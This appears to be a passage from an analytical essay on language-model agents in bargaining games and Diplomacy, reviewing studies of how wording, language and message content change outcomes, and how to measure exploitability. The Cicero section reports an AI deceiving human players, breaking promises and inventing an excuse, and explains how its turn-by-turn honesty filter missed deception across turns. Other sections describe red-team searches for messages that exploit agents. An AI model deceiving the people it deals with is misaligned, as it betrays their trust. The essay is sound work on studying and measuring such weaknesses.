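Translation should change only the wording of a message, since the standard theory of cheap talk treats the choice of language as arbitrary. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models play three games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They used every ordered pair of different models from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran 360 games per language for each type of game. They kept the rules, payoffs and model settings the same across languages. For the Indian languages, they added an instruction to each prompt to speak and bargain only in that language.

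The clearest differences were in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide 100 units and both get nothing if the other refuses:

| Language | Accepted | Average first offer | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 62.1 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 59.4 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 63.3 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 58.6 |

The drop in acceptance was statistically significant in Punjabi and Gujarati but not in Hindi. In Punjabi, the lower offers could explain the refusals. The Gujarati result is more interesting because players accepted less often even though the average first offer was almost the same as in English. This is the closest any of the five studies comes to holding offers fixed, but the match is loose because first offers varied more in Gujarati than in English and players often negotiated further before deciding. Both players had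 also received the language instruction, so the listener's own standards may have changed.

Payoffs in the other languages didn't differ significantly from those in English in any of the three games. In a buying and selling game, the average seller got 7.1 of the 20 units at stake in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages. In a resource exchange game, players traded about 16% more in the Indian languages but ended up with nearly the same totals. Some models' payoffs changed more than these averages did. As a seller, GPT-4o got between 19.1 and 20.0 units in English, depending on its opponent, but only between 13.3 and 16.5 in Gujarati.

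Sinha and colleagues also repeated the ultimatum game with two rephrased versions of the language instruction and one in the language's own script. The differences in acceptance and the low Punjabi offers persisted, which suggests that they didn't depend on one particular wording. But with one rephrasing, the Punjabi-speaking proposer came out ahead in 70.8% of games, compared with 52.2% to 56.7% with the other versions. They treat this as noise, but if each version had 360 independent games, even the smallest gap, 14 points, would be about four standard errors, so the phrasing may well have affected the result.

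### Bargaining with the words removed

Liang and Xu compared negotiations with messages to negotiations without any. A buyer and a seller took turns making offers, for up to ten rounds, on a contract that set a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, while the seller knew only that both were equally likely. In the main version, each formal offer came with a message. In the other version, agents could only send numbers and accept or reject. The costs, retail price and other conditions were identical, but the agents could choose different offers in the two versions. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against themselves in 2,160 negotiations with words and 2,160 without.

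Removing the words made little difference on average. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and negotiations took 3.15 rounds instead of 2.98. The two sides together captured 92.8% of the largest possible joint profit, down from 95.4%. These small losses are statistically significant. The strongest model from each company reached agreement every time in both versions, while the agreement rate of the weakest three dropped from 96.8% to 90.6%.

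The average division of the profit hardly changed either, with the buyer's share rising from 53.5% to 54.8%. But the results for individual models moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Buyer's share with words | Buyer's share without words | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | yes |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | no |
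| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | no |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | no |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | no |

Words helped the sellers when GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini played both sides, and helped the buyers when either of the two Gemini 3 models did. The average absolute change across the nine models is 6.4 points, about five times the change in the overall figure.

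The jump of 24 points for GPT-4o-mini is only 0.33 standard deviations when measured against the usual variation between negotiations, similar to the 0.30 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's results varied enormously, probably because it often agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, which pushes the other side's share of the joint profit above 100%. Qwen3-32B's drop of 6.6 points wasn't significant, but it was larger than the significant drop for Gemini 3 Flash, so Liang and Xu's result doesn't show that wording has no effect on Qwen3-32B.

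Removing messages is also a different test from changing their wording. The other side can react to a message, but writing it may also help the sender choose sensible numbers. Since each model played both sides, the experiment can't separate these effects. A model could do almost equally well with or without ordinary messages and still respond badly to an unusual message that neither version of the experiment included.

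### One person in need or a whole group

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, studied a game in which one agent asks for money from another that holds 100 dollars. The holder is told to keep as much as possible, but may donate if it thinks this reasonable. The requester may appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but may not threaten or deceive. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games, and each agent met every other in both roles. The agents included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, several small open models and two models the researchers had trained to persuade.

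In half the games, the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group of people in a crisis. The holder's instructions stayed the same. The requester's messages included a named protagonist in 79.9% of turns for one person and 43.5% for a group, but holders gave similar shares of the money, 19.8% for one person and 22.0% for a group. Sadab and colleagues found no significant difference in giving. They also ruled out an average effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations, or about 6.50 dollars a game, but couldn't rule out an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

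Which model held the money mattered much more than which model asked for it. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variance in the amount given, and the requester's for 2%. Part of this gap comes from three holders that almost never gave anything and from the two models trained to persuade, which gave away a lot. Without those five models, the figures were 22% and 4%. The most resistant holders usually refused the first request. More capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30% of its money, while the small model Qwen3-8B gave away only 12%.

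Sadab and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a request "gains an attacker little". The claim is well supported as a description of the average effect of this one change. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they note that a null result for one contrast isn't a null result for message content in general and that optimised requesters could take more. The change also wasn't only in wording, since an appeal for a group is a slightly different request from an appeal for one person, and the prompt for group appeals left reciprocity off the list of permitted tactics.

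### Why the results differ

Liang and Xu contrast their results with those of Vaccaro and colleagues, and point to the structure of the offers. When a formal offer has its own field and the profit depends only on the numbers, an agent can evaluate the deal without relying on the words. In an open conversation, the offer itself is made in words, so wording can more easily affect how the other side understands it. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit Sadab and colleagues' game. Their holder has no profit to calculate and gains no money by giving any away, so wording should matter more there than in a supply contract. Yet changing the appeal had almost no average effect.

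It helps to look at whose instructions the researchers changed:

| Study | What varied | Whose instructions varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, buyers | Emotion | The side that accepts or rejects | Deal rates from 0.39% to 28.91% |
| Luca and colleagues, sellers | Emotion | The side that sets the price | Deal rates from 5.95% to 17.98% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Warmth | Each agent's own | More deals with warmth, but less from each |
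| Sinha and colleagues | Language | Both sides | Ultimatum acceptance from 84.4% to 93.1% |
| Liang and Xu | Words or numbers only | Both sides | Agreement of 98.9% or 96.4% |
| Sadab and colleagues | Subject of the appeal | The side that asks | 19.8% or 22.0% of the money given |

The largest effect appears where researchers changed the deciding agent's instructions. Among the results in this table that come from changing only one side, the smallest difference appears where those instructions stayed the same. The games are too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that much of the apparent effect of manner comes from agents changing their own decisions. That part of the effect isn't evidence against treating messages with the same intent as interchangeable. The seller results in *Deal Me Maybe* and the Gujarati refusals are better evidence against it, though in both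 cases the offers or the listener's instructions also varied.

The model on the receiving side also matters, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for others. Vaccaro and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini, the model whose division of profit changed most when Liang and Xu removed the words. Their findings on warmth might therefore be weaker with another model. Liang and Xu found no significant change in the division for GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max, but they did find one for Gemini 3 Pro, another of the strongest models they tested.

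### The average wording and the best wording

All five studies compare averages. Exploitability depends on the most that an opponent can win, which is a different quantity. Suppose that an opponent wants to express intent $z$ after conversation $h$, and let $u(m)$ be what it wins on average if it sends message $m$ and plays the rest of the game as well as possible. With a faithful generator,

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim G(\cdot \mid h, z)}[u(m)] \leq \max_{m:\,P(h,m)=z} u(m).$$

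The left side is what the opponent gets when it chooses the intent and leaves the wording to the generator, and the right side is what it gets when it chooses the best wording itself. The two sides are equal only if every wording the generator uses is as good as the best one, and a small difference between two averages does not limit the gap between the two sides. This was the problem in the coin game, where averaging over two wordings hid a loss of 0.8 per round.

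In Sadab and colleagues' game, the average amount a holder gives can hide its response to a rare wording. For example, a holder could give 20 dollars in response to 999 out of 1,000 equally likely wordings and 100 dollars in response to the remaining one, for an average of 20.08 dollars. If researchers removed the dangerous wording, the average would fall by 8 cents, far too little for a test of about a thousand games to detect. But an opponent who knew that wording could use it to get 80 dollars more than usual every time.

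The best wording can be worth finding even if no single wording is so dramatic. In the tournament, the standard deviation of the amount given was about 33 dollars. A requester's share of 2% of the variance therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.02} \times 33 \approx 4.7 \text{ dollars}.$$

If earnings varied this much across wordings of one request and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 wordings would earn about 2.5 standard deviations more than the average, or 12 dollars. The actual requesters' average takings ranged from 14.6% to 31.9% of the money, excluding Qwen3-8B, which had many failed calls in that role. These requesters differed in more than their wording, but an attacker would pick the best one rather than a typical one.

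Averages also hide opposite effects. Removing the words helped buyers with GPT-5-mini but hurt them with Gemini 3 Flash, so a buyer who knew the other side's model might talk in one case and send only numbers in the other. Sadab and colleagues looked for similar variation in the responses to their two appeals. The effect didn't vary more between requesters than chance would predict (*p* = 0.47), but the result for holders was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Some holders may therefore have responded more to one person and others more to a group, and a requester who knew the holder could use that difference.

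### When a search finds nothing

A natural next step is to try many wordings and see whether any does well. If one does, and keeps doing well in new games, it gives a lower bound on what an opponent can win, but a failed search is harder to interpret.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the messages that a tester might send would exploit the agent, and the tester tries $N$ of them independently. The probability of missing every one is

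$$(1 - q)^N.$$

If one message in 1,000 works, a tester who tries 100 messages has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. Trying 3,000 reduces that chance to 5%. After $N$ failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that $q$ is below about $3/N$, or 0.3% after 1,000 failures. An opponent needs only one working message, and up to 3 × 10²⁷ could still remain, even if the tester could sample evenly from the 10³⁰ or so sensible 20-word messages imagined earlier.

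The limit also applies only to the kinds of messages the tester samples. A language model asked for polite variations of an offer will rarely produce a rambling apology or a mixture of three languages, so thousands of failures provide almost no evidence about such messages. An opponent who learns from the agent's replies doesn't sample at random, and may quickly reach messages that are extremely rare in the tester's sample. Lisý and Bowling's simplified poker opponent likewise missed a way to win with the listed bets.

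The result of a search can depend heavily on the target. For example, Sadab and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on messages from successful requesters. Against two weak holders that the model hadn't met in training, this raised the amount it took from 43.6% to 68.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 9 to 40 points. An earlier, smaller run with a partly different pair of holders had shown a 15-point gain that could have been chance. The trained requester could change what it asked for as well as how it asked, so wording accounts for an unknown part of the gain. Still, a modest amount of training achieved far more than the change from one person to a group.

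They then trained the same small model as a holder, using refusals from two models that almost never gave anything away. Against this holder, the trained requester took only 2.1%. This is good evidence that training can protect an agent from a requester of this kind, but it doesn't measure the holder's worst case, because the requester had learned from games against other holders and had no chance to adapt to this one. The holder also had an advantage, since 16% of the refusals it learned from were replies to the same two models from which the requester had learned how to ask. A requester trained against this holder might also have taken almost nothing, or it might have found a request that the holder would grant.

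## Message content that the intents leave out

Besides rewording an offer or a request, an opponent could send a message that fits no listed intent, such as a rumour about another player. If such messages can benefit the sender, the first premise of the inference from intents to free text is false, because it says that every beneficial message falls under a listed intent. Diplomacy is a good test of this premise because players can say anything, their orders show what they did afterwards, and Cicero's intents consist only of orders.

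Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, describe a message from Turkey to Russia in a game between people. Turkey admits to having betrayed Russia before, proposes attacks on Warsaw or Moscow, and claims that all the other players would only use Russia. Russia then attacked both places. Cicero's intents could express the proposed attacks, but not the admission or the claim about the other players, either of which may have won Russia over. (Nobody recorded what Russia had planned beforehand, so it may not have needed persuading.)

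Players send many other kinds of content that a list of orders leaves out. The first four examples below come from Wongkamjan and colleagues and the last two from Li and colleagues:

| Content | Example | What it might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Did Turkey talk to you?" | Reveals who is allied with whom |
| Claim about a third player | "Russia is planning to take you out as soon as possible." | Draws armies to the wrong border |
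| Reason | "It might help you hold London" | Makes a threatening move look helpful |
| Relationship building | An offer to form "the strongest alliance in the game" | Makes later requests easier |
| Private information | "England has told me that he will support his army into Belgium." | Turns the listener against England |
| Promise about later turns | "We never stab each other and pass any intel possible." | Persuades the listener to leave a border open |

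Cicero's definition still gives each of these messages an intent, but an opponent that can choose only intents can't control everything the messages say. It can choose "Germany moves east" and leave the wording to the generator, but it can't choose to start a rumour about Russia. A list of negotiating moves also doesn't cover the possibility that a language model may treat part of an incoming message as an instruction.

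### Parsing Diplomacy messages into moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues connected messages to moves to study how Cicero persuades and deceives people. They used abstract meaning representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of actions and the people or things involved in them. Annotators wrote these graphs for 8,878 utterances from human games. They left 4,412 graphs (50%) empty because the utterance expressed no move, as in "Lemme think about your idea". Only 598 (7%) contained all the necessary information. The rest left something out, such as which unit should move or what a player was agreeing to.

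These figures show how much of the talk a list of moves omits, but not how much that talk matters. To measure its effects, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser on the graphs and ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The people knew that they were facing a program. Before each turn's conversation, they entered the orders they were planning to give, and Cicero's own intents served the same purpose. If player $i$ suggests move $a$ to player $j$, the suggestion counts as persuasive when

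$$a \notin I_j \quad \text{and} \quad a \in F_j,$$

where $I_j$ is the set of orders that $j$ planned before talking and $F_j$ is the set that $j$ finally gave. A commitment by $i$ to make move $a$ counts as broken when $a \notin F_i$.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that persuaded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
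| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded one another. It was also harder to persuade than they were. The figures for broken commitments are rough. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found that 19 of the detector's 39 flags were false alarms and that it had missed 8 of the 28 real cases. The persuasion figures are more reliable, since about 81% of the persuasion cases the detector flagged were correct.

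The detector can find a lie only if the lie is about a move. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a person playing Italy, who replied "Of course!" without meaning it. No order contradicts that answer, so the detector did not flag it. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people often lied about relationships in this way.

The players also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero and 45 to other people as lies, or about 5% and 2% of what they sent to each. In a sample of 1,611 outgoing messages, experts agreed with only 3 of the 75 that the senders had marked as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as a sign that players' labels aren't always correct, but a sender can also know that a message is false when nothing in the text or the orders shows it. Some messages marked as true also proved false. One player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as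 true and then moved there, perhaps after a change of mind.

The best evidence that the omitted content doesn't matter comes from 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three either wrote freely, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old games. Messages about game actions gave the best results, but their advantage over random messages was only 0.2 supply centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with a 2.8-centre advantage for playing France instead of Russia.

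So Cicero did no better writing freely than discussing actions alone. But if random messages do about as well as sensible ones, conversation hardly mattered in these games, and we can't learn from them which parts of a conversation matter when it does. Cicero's planner also can't choose to give a reason or ask a question, whereas a person who has noticed that Cicero reacts to a certain kind of claim could make that kind of claim on purpose.

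### How Cicero broke its word

Meta described Cicero as largely honest, and a member of the team wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this with examples from its games:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
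- Also as France, it agreed with England to set up a demilitarised zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute breakdown, it explained its absence by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the invasion with Germany. This sequence shows that Cicero told its two neighbours incompatible things. It is weaker evidence of a lasting plan to deceive, because Cicero recalculates its orders whenever it sends or receives a message, and the conversation doesn't reveal which orders it was planning at each point. Park and colleagues' claim that Cicero never meant to keep the promise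 requires an intention, which goes beyond their definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth.

They also chose striking examples and gave no rate, while Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. The two findings are compatible because a player can keep nearly all of its promises and win by breaking the most important one.

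This could happen in a program trained to be honest because the filter that compares Cicero's messages with its plan covers only the current turn's orders. An agreement on a demilitarised zone can pass the filter if Cicero plans to stay out this turn, even if it attacks on the next. The story about the girlfriend can pass because it has nothing to do with orders.

A player can therefore be honest about the current turn and still mislead someone over a whole game. Suppose France tells England four turns in a row that its fleet will stay in Brest that turn, and keeps its word each time. England concludes that the coast is safe and sends its fleets north. On the fifth turn, France says nothing about its fleet and sails into the English Channel. All four messages were true and France broke no commitment, but if it had intended the attack from the start, it deceived England. Wongkamjan and colleagues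 point out that some top players deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything untrue.

Intents that cover only the current turn can still represent France's scheme, because it consists of ordinary promises made in a particular sequence. A solver could find the scheme only by analysing all five turns together, which Cicero's planner doesn't do. A promise of alliance until the end of the game is harder to represent. It doesn't commit the speaker to a particular order on any turn, so it may be unclear when the speaker has broken it.

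### Eight tactics in 4,000 games

Li and colleagues looked for kinds of content that accompany success. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, label the messages in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy for eight negotiation tactics. They then compared each player's use of the tactics with the number of supply centres gained or lost that year. The last column adjusts for the amount of text and the other tactics:

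| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Before the adjustment, all eight tactics are associated with success, largely because successful players write more of everything. Afterwards, only two tactics, discussing moves and building rapport, have clearly positive coefficients. (The paper's text gives 0.51 for rapport, but the full regression results give 0.41.) Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning and credibility work best and that players distrust emotional appeals. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. The coefficient for giving reasons is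 negative, and rapport, which they class as an emotional appeal, has the second-largest positive coefficient.

A list of intents made up of orders covers talk about moves, the strongest predictor of success, but leaves out rapport, the next strongest. Neither predicts much on its own. Statistical models using all eight tactics and the length of the messages correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

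The study also can't show that rapport causes success. Players may be friendlier when a game is going well, or a skilled player may be good at both strategy and conversation. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners used about 20 tactics a year and losers 12.5. Being ahead therefore doesn't fully explain why winners used more tactics, but they could still have been better players in other ways.

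The labels are also uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages and reached an agreement of 0.678, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with them only moderately on average. Agreement was highest for apologies and compliments, lowest for personal thoughts, and in between for rapport and talk about moves. Apologies are rare, so a labeller who always answered "no" would usually be right, which makes the high agreement on them less impressive.

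### Numbers that the receiver acts on

A tactic such as rapport could be added to the list of intents, but it is less clear what intent would describe a row of numbers. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange messages and then play four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, each message had to be exactly ten numbers, and nobody told the models what the numbers should mean. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompts made each player either cooperative or selfish.

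The models mostly repeated numbers from the game's payoffs. In Stag Hunt, a version of the hunters' game described earlier, the cooperative player often sent ten 4s, 4 being the payoff each player gets if both cooperate, and the selfish player answered with ten 3s. In the 18 rounds with this exact exchange, the player who sent the 4s cooperated in nine and defected in nine, so a parser that labelled the 4s as a promise to cooperate would have been wrong half the time.

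The numbers still seemed to affect the receivers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether a player's move in one-round games was statistically related to the numbers it had received, separately for each combination of model, game and pair of personalities:

| Source of the numbers | Combinations with a significant relationship |
|---|---|
| A model told to send a message | 21 of 60 |
| A model told to write random numbers | 23 of 57 |
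| A random number generator | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each row. Buscemi and colleagues argue that the message received must influence the move because nothing else varies between rounds. But for the player who writes first, the numbers in its own message also vary, and they can influence both the other player's reply and its own later move. Some of the significant results may therefore reflect players acting on their own messages.

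Randomly generated numbers also had an effect, though a different one. When two cooperative copies of Mistral Large played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 59% of the time after receiving such numbers and 95% of the time in the other conditions. Which numbers they received made no detectable difference. An opponent could therefore use this effect by sending meaningless numbers. The researchers had instructed the models to send numbers, so the experiment doesn't suggest that models would do so on their own.

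### One sentence before each round

The presence of a message can change play even more in longer games. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small open-weight models play ten rounds of the same four kinds of game. Some pairs exchanged one sentence each before every round, and others played in silence. The researchers measured how often a player changed its move from one round to the next. On average, messages reduced this switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and rose significantly in five.

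Two of the four models produced most of this effect. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move 94% of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 92% of the time, and most of their players alternated between the two moves throughout the game. With messages, the figures fell to about 11% and 18%. The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, switched much less without messages and improved by 14.5 and 8.3 points. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that the alternation might come from a tendency not to repeat the most recent move in the prompt, and they didn't test other ways of presenting past rounds. All four models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

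To separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. Compared with no message, the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, and a piece of unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered switching about as much as the real message did (4.8 and 4.4 points). The effect of unrelated text also depended on who seemed to have written it. When the researchers presented it as the partner's message, it increased switching in all four models, by as much as 10.9 points in Granite.

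If researchers analysed these games using only the two moves, they would describe Qwen as a player that alternates between them. An opponent could exploit that pattern, but the description would be wrong once the players started exchanging messages. Adding intents such as "promise to cooperate" would help, but the analysis would still omit an opponent's option to send irrelevant text.

### Recording a move without the means of causing it

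A defender of intents can correctly reply that this content isn't needed to work out who won. Rapport, a rumour or a row of 4s affects the result only if it changes somebody's later move, and the abstract game records every move. In Diplomacy, for example, the orders determine the result whatever the players said to each other.

Exploitability depends on what an opponent could have done, however, and not only on what happened. Suppose an agent either guards a border or leaves it open, and its neighbour either attacks or waits. An attack wins the neighbour 1 if the border is open and loses 1 if it is guarded, while waiting earns 0. The game is zero-sum, and its value is 0 because the agent can always stand guard. If the agent leaves the border open with probability $p$ after a message, the neighbour can earn

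$$V(p) = \max(0, 2p - 1).$$

The listed intents are "propose peace" and "say nothing", and the agent leaves the border open 20% of the time after either. The neighbour would lose 0.6 on average by attacking, so it waits, and exploitability over intents is 0. But if an apology for an old betrayal, which isn't on the list, raises the chance of an open border to 70%, a neighbour who apologises and then attacks earns 0.4 on average. The abstract game includes the open border and the attack, but not the apology that makes the attack profitable.

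Recording more games wouldn't solve this. If neighbours apologised in 10% of the recorded conversations, the agent would leave the border open in 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25% of them. An analyst who sees only the moves would conclude that attacking still loses 0.5 on average. That average includes the effect of the apologies, but the abstract game doesn't give the opponent the option to apologise.

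The reply does hold if a listed intent works at least as well as the omitted message. If the list also contained a threat after which the agent left the border open 80% of the time, the neighbour could earn 0.6 by threatening and wouldn't need the apology. In this game, an omitted message can't add anything if the agent's response to it lies between its responses to two listed intents, because $V$ is never higher between two points than at the higher of the two. The reply also holds for an agent that reads only the parser's labels, since it never sees the omitted content.

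Relationship building makes the condition harder to check, because its effect may come much later. A compliment on the first turn might not change the agent's orders that turn but still make it more likely to trust its neighbour on the fifth. Researchers who compared only the immediate responses would see no difference between the compliment and silence, so they would have to compare how the agent behaves over the rest of the game, including how it responds to later messages.

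## Measuring and closing the gap

An agent may lose to an opponent because its strategy is poor, because it reacts to wording, or because it reacts to content that the list of intents leaves out. Researchers can separate these causes by testing the same agent against three opponents, each with more freedom than the last.

### Three scores for one agent

The most restricted opponent chooses intents and leaves the wording to the generator. The most it can win on average is $b_Z(\sigma)$, as before. The next opponent chooses an intent and then writes any message that the parser assigns to that intent. It may also send anything the generator writes, so it can always copy the restricted opponent. Call the most it can win $b_W(\sigma)$. The last opponent may send any message and can win $b_M(\sigma)$. Each opponent has all the options of the previous one, so

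$$b_Z(\sigma) \leq b_W(\sigma) \leq b_M(\sigma).$$

The wording gap, $b_W - b_Z$, is what the opponent gains by choosing its words. The content gap, $b_M - b_W$, is what it gains from messages outside the list. All three opponents should be able to read the agent's full replies. Otherwise, part of a gap could come from differences in what the opponents read rather than in what they write.

In an invented example, a program is selling a bicycle for either 140 or 100 dollars. The buyer sends one message, and then the program sets the price. The buyer will pay either price, so the buyer's saving equals the seller's loss. A seller that always charged 140 would lose nothing, so the value of the game is a saving of 0, and each score is also an exploitability. The list contains two intents, asking for a discount and staying silent.

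| Buyer's message | Intent | Chance of paying 100 | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | stay silent | 5% | $2 |
| "Could you do 100?" | ask for a discount | 10% | $4 |
| "Would you kindly consider 100?" | ask for a discount | 40% | $16 |
| A request for 100 in rhyme | ask for a discount | 60% | $24 |
| "Your manager has already approved 100." | not listed | 90% | $36 |

The generator writes the plain request and the polite one equally often and never rhymes, so asking for a discount saves the restricted buyer 10 dollars on average. A buyer who picks the wording saves 24 dollars by rhyming, and a buyer who can send anything saves 36 dollars by lying about the manager. The wording gap is therefore 14 dollars and the content gap is 12.

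These figures call for different repairs. If the designers trained the seller to treat all requests alike, giving a discount 25% of the time, the wording gap would disappear, but the lie would still save the buyer 36 dollars. A better strategy for ordinary requests would lower $b_Z$, but it might not change the savings from the lie either.

### What to report beside the scores

Parser errors can move losses from one gap to the other. If the parser labels the lie as a request for a discount because it mentions 100, the buyer who is limited to listed intents can send it. $b_W$ then rises to 36 and the content gap falls to 0, although the seller hasn't changed. A parser's accuracy on ordinary messages is a poor measure of this risk, because a search for profitable messages may favour those it mislabels. People should check the labels of the most profitable messages.

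The search budget matters because researchers can rarely compute the two larger scores exactly. If a search misses the rhyme and stops at the polite request, the measured gaps become 6 and 20 dollars instead of 14 and 12, and too much of the loss appears to come from content. Researchers should report how many games against the agent each search used, and ideally give all three searches the same number of games.

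Researchers also need new games for the final score. If 100 wordings each had a 25% chance of earning the discount and researchers tried each one 20 times, the luckiest wording would probably succeed about half the time, so it would appear to save 20 dollars when it really saves 10. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which has language models play a version of matching pennies, avoids this error by choosing the opponent's move from half of a model's replies and scoring that move on the other half. It also gives bounds for an opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities. When Claude Haiku 5.5 had access to a randomiser, the fitted opponent gained −1.5% of its equilibrium payoff, which looks like no weakness. But the bounds for the fully informed opponent ran from 0 to 14.3%, so a considerable weakness was still possible.

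Finally, a report should state where the payoffs come from. Gemp and colleagues' scoring model credited players with trades that never happened, and a search would exploit such mistakes. Computing payoffs in code from the agreed price avoids this, but it doesn't ensure that scores hold against new opponents. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), sellers trained against a fixed pool of buyers, with rewards computed in code. One seller's gains came mostly from the buyer in its own model family. When it failed to reach a deal, it kept making counter-offers without conceding.

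### Learned best responses

Once an agent's strategy is fixed, finding the best opponent against it becomes an ordinary learning problem, because the agent is part of the environment. Timbers and colleagues used this to train an opponent, which they call an approximate best response. It searches possible continuations of the game, guided by a neural network that learns which moves are promising and how positions tend to end. In games with hidden cards, it uses the agent's known strategy to estimate which cards the agent holds.

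Like any particular opponent, a trained one gives only a lower bound on what the best opponent could win, apart from sampling error. How close the bound comes depends on the method and the target. Timbers and colleagues tried their method and local best response, Lisý and Bowling's simplified poker opponent, on three very weak players in a version of Texas Hold'em with four possible actions. The exact values are known, and all figures are in big blinds per game, added over the two seats:

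| Weak player | Exact value | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the possible winnings against a player that the other exploited almost fully. Both figures are lower bounds, so the higher one is always more informative, and it makes sense to run several kinds of search.

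Timbers and colleagues also found that local best response often won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the pot or go all-in. In Lisý and Bowling's results too, folding and calling alone sometimes won more than a set of 56 bets that included those two options. A true best response can't do worse with more options, because it can ignore the extra ones, but the local search can, probably because it assumes that nobody will bet again after its move. A longer list gives it more chances to pick a bet that looks good only under that assumption.

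The same thing could happen with messages. A search over all possible text might find a story that saves the bicycle buyer 20 dollars but never try rhyming. The measured content gap would then be 20 − 24 = −4 dollars, although the true gap can't be negative. To prevent this, researchers can start each search from the best strategy that the more restricted search found, and replace it only with one that does better in new games. A measured gap of 0 could still mean that the search missed a better strategy.

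Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for opponents of language agents using only the profit from each game. Their program starts with a few prompts for the attacking model, writes variations of each, plays several games with every variation and keeps the most profitable ones for the next round. In one game, two players with costs of 30 each divided 100 units, and both got 0 if they failed to agree. They could send free-text messages alongside formal proposals, so the rules determined the payoffs. These were the attacker's average profits in 20 separate games before and after the search:

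| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 |

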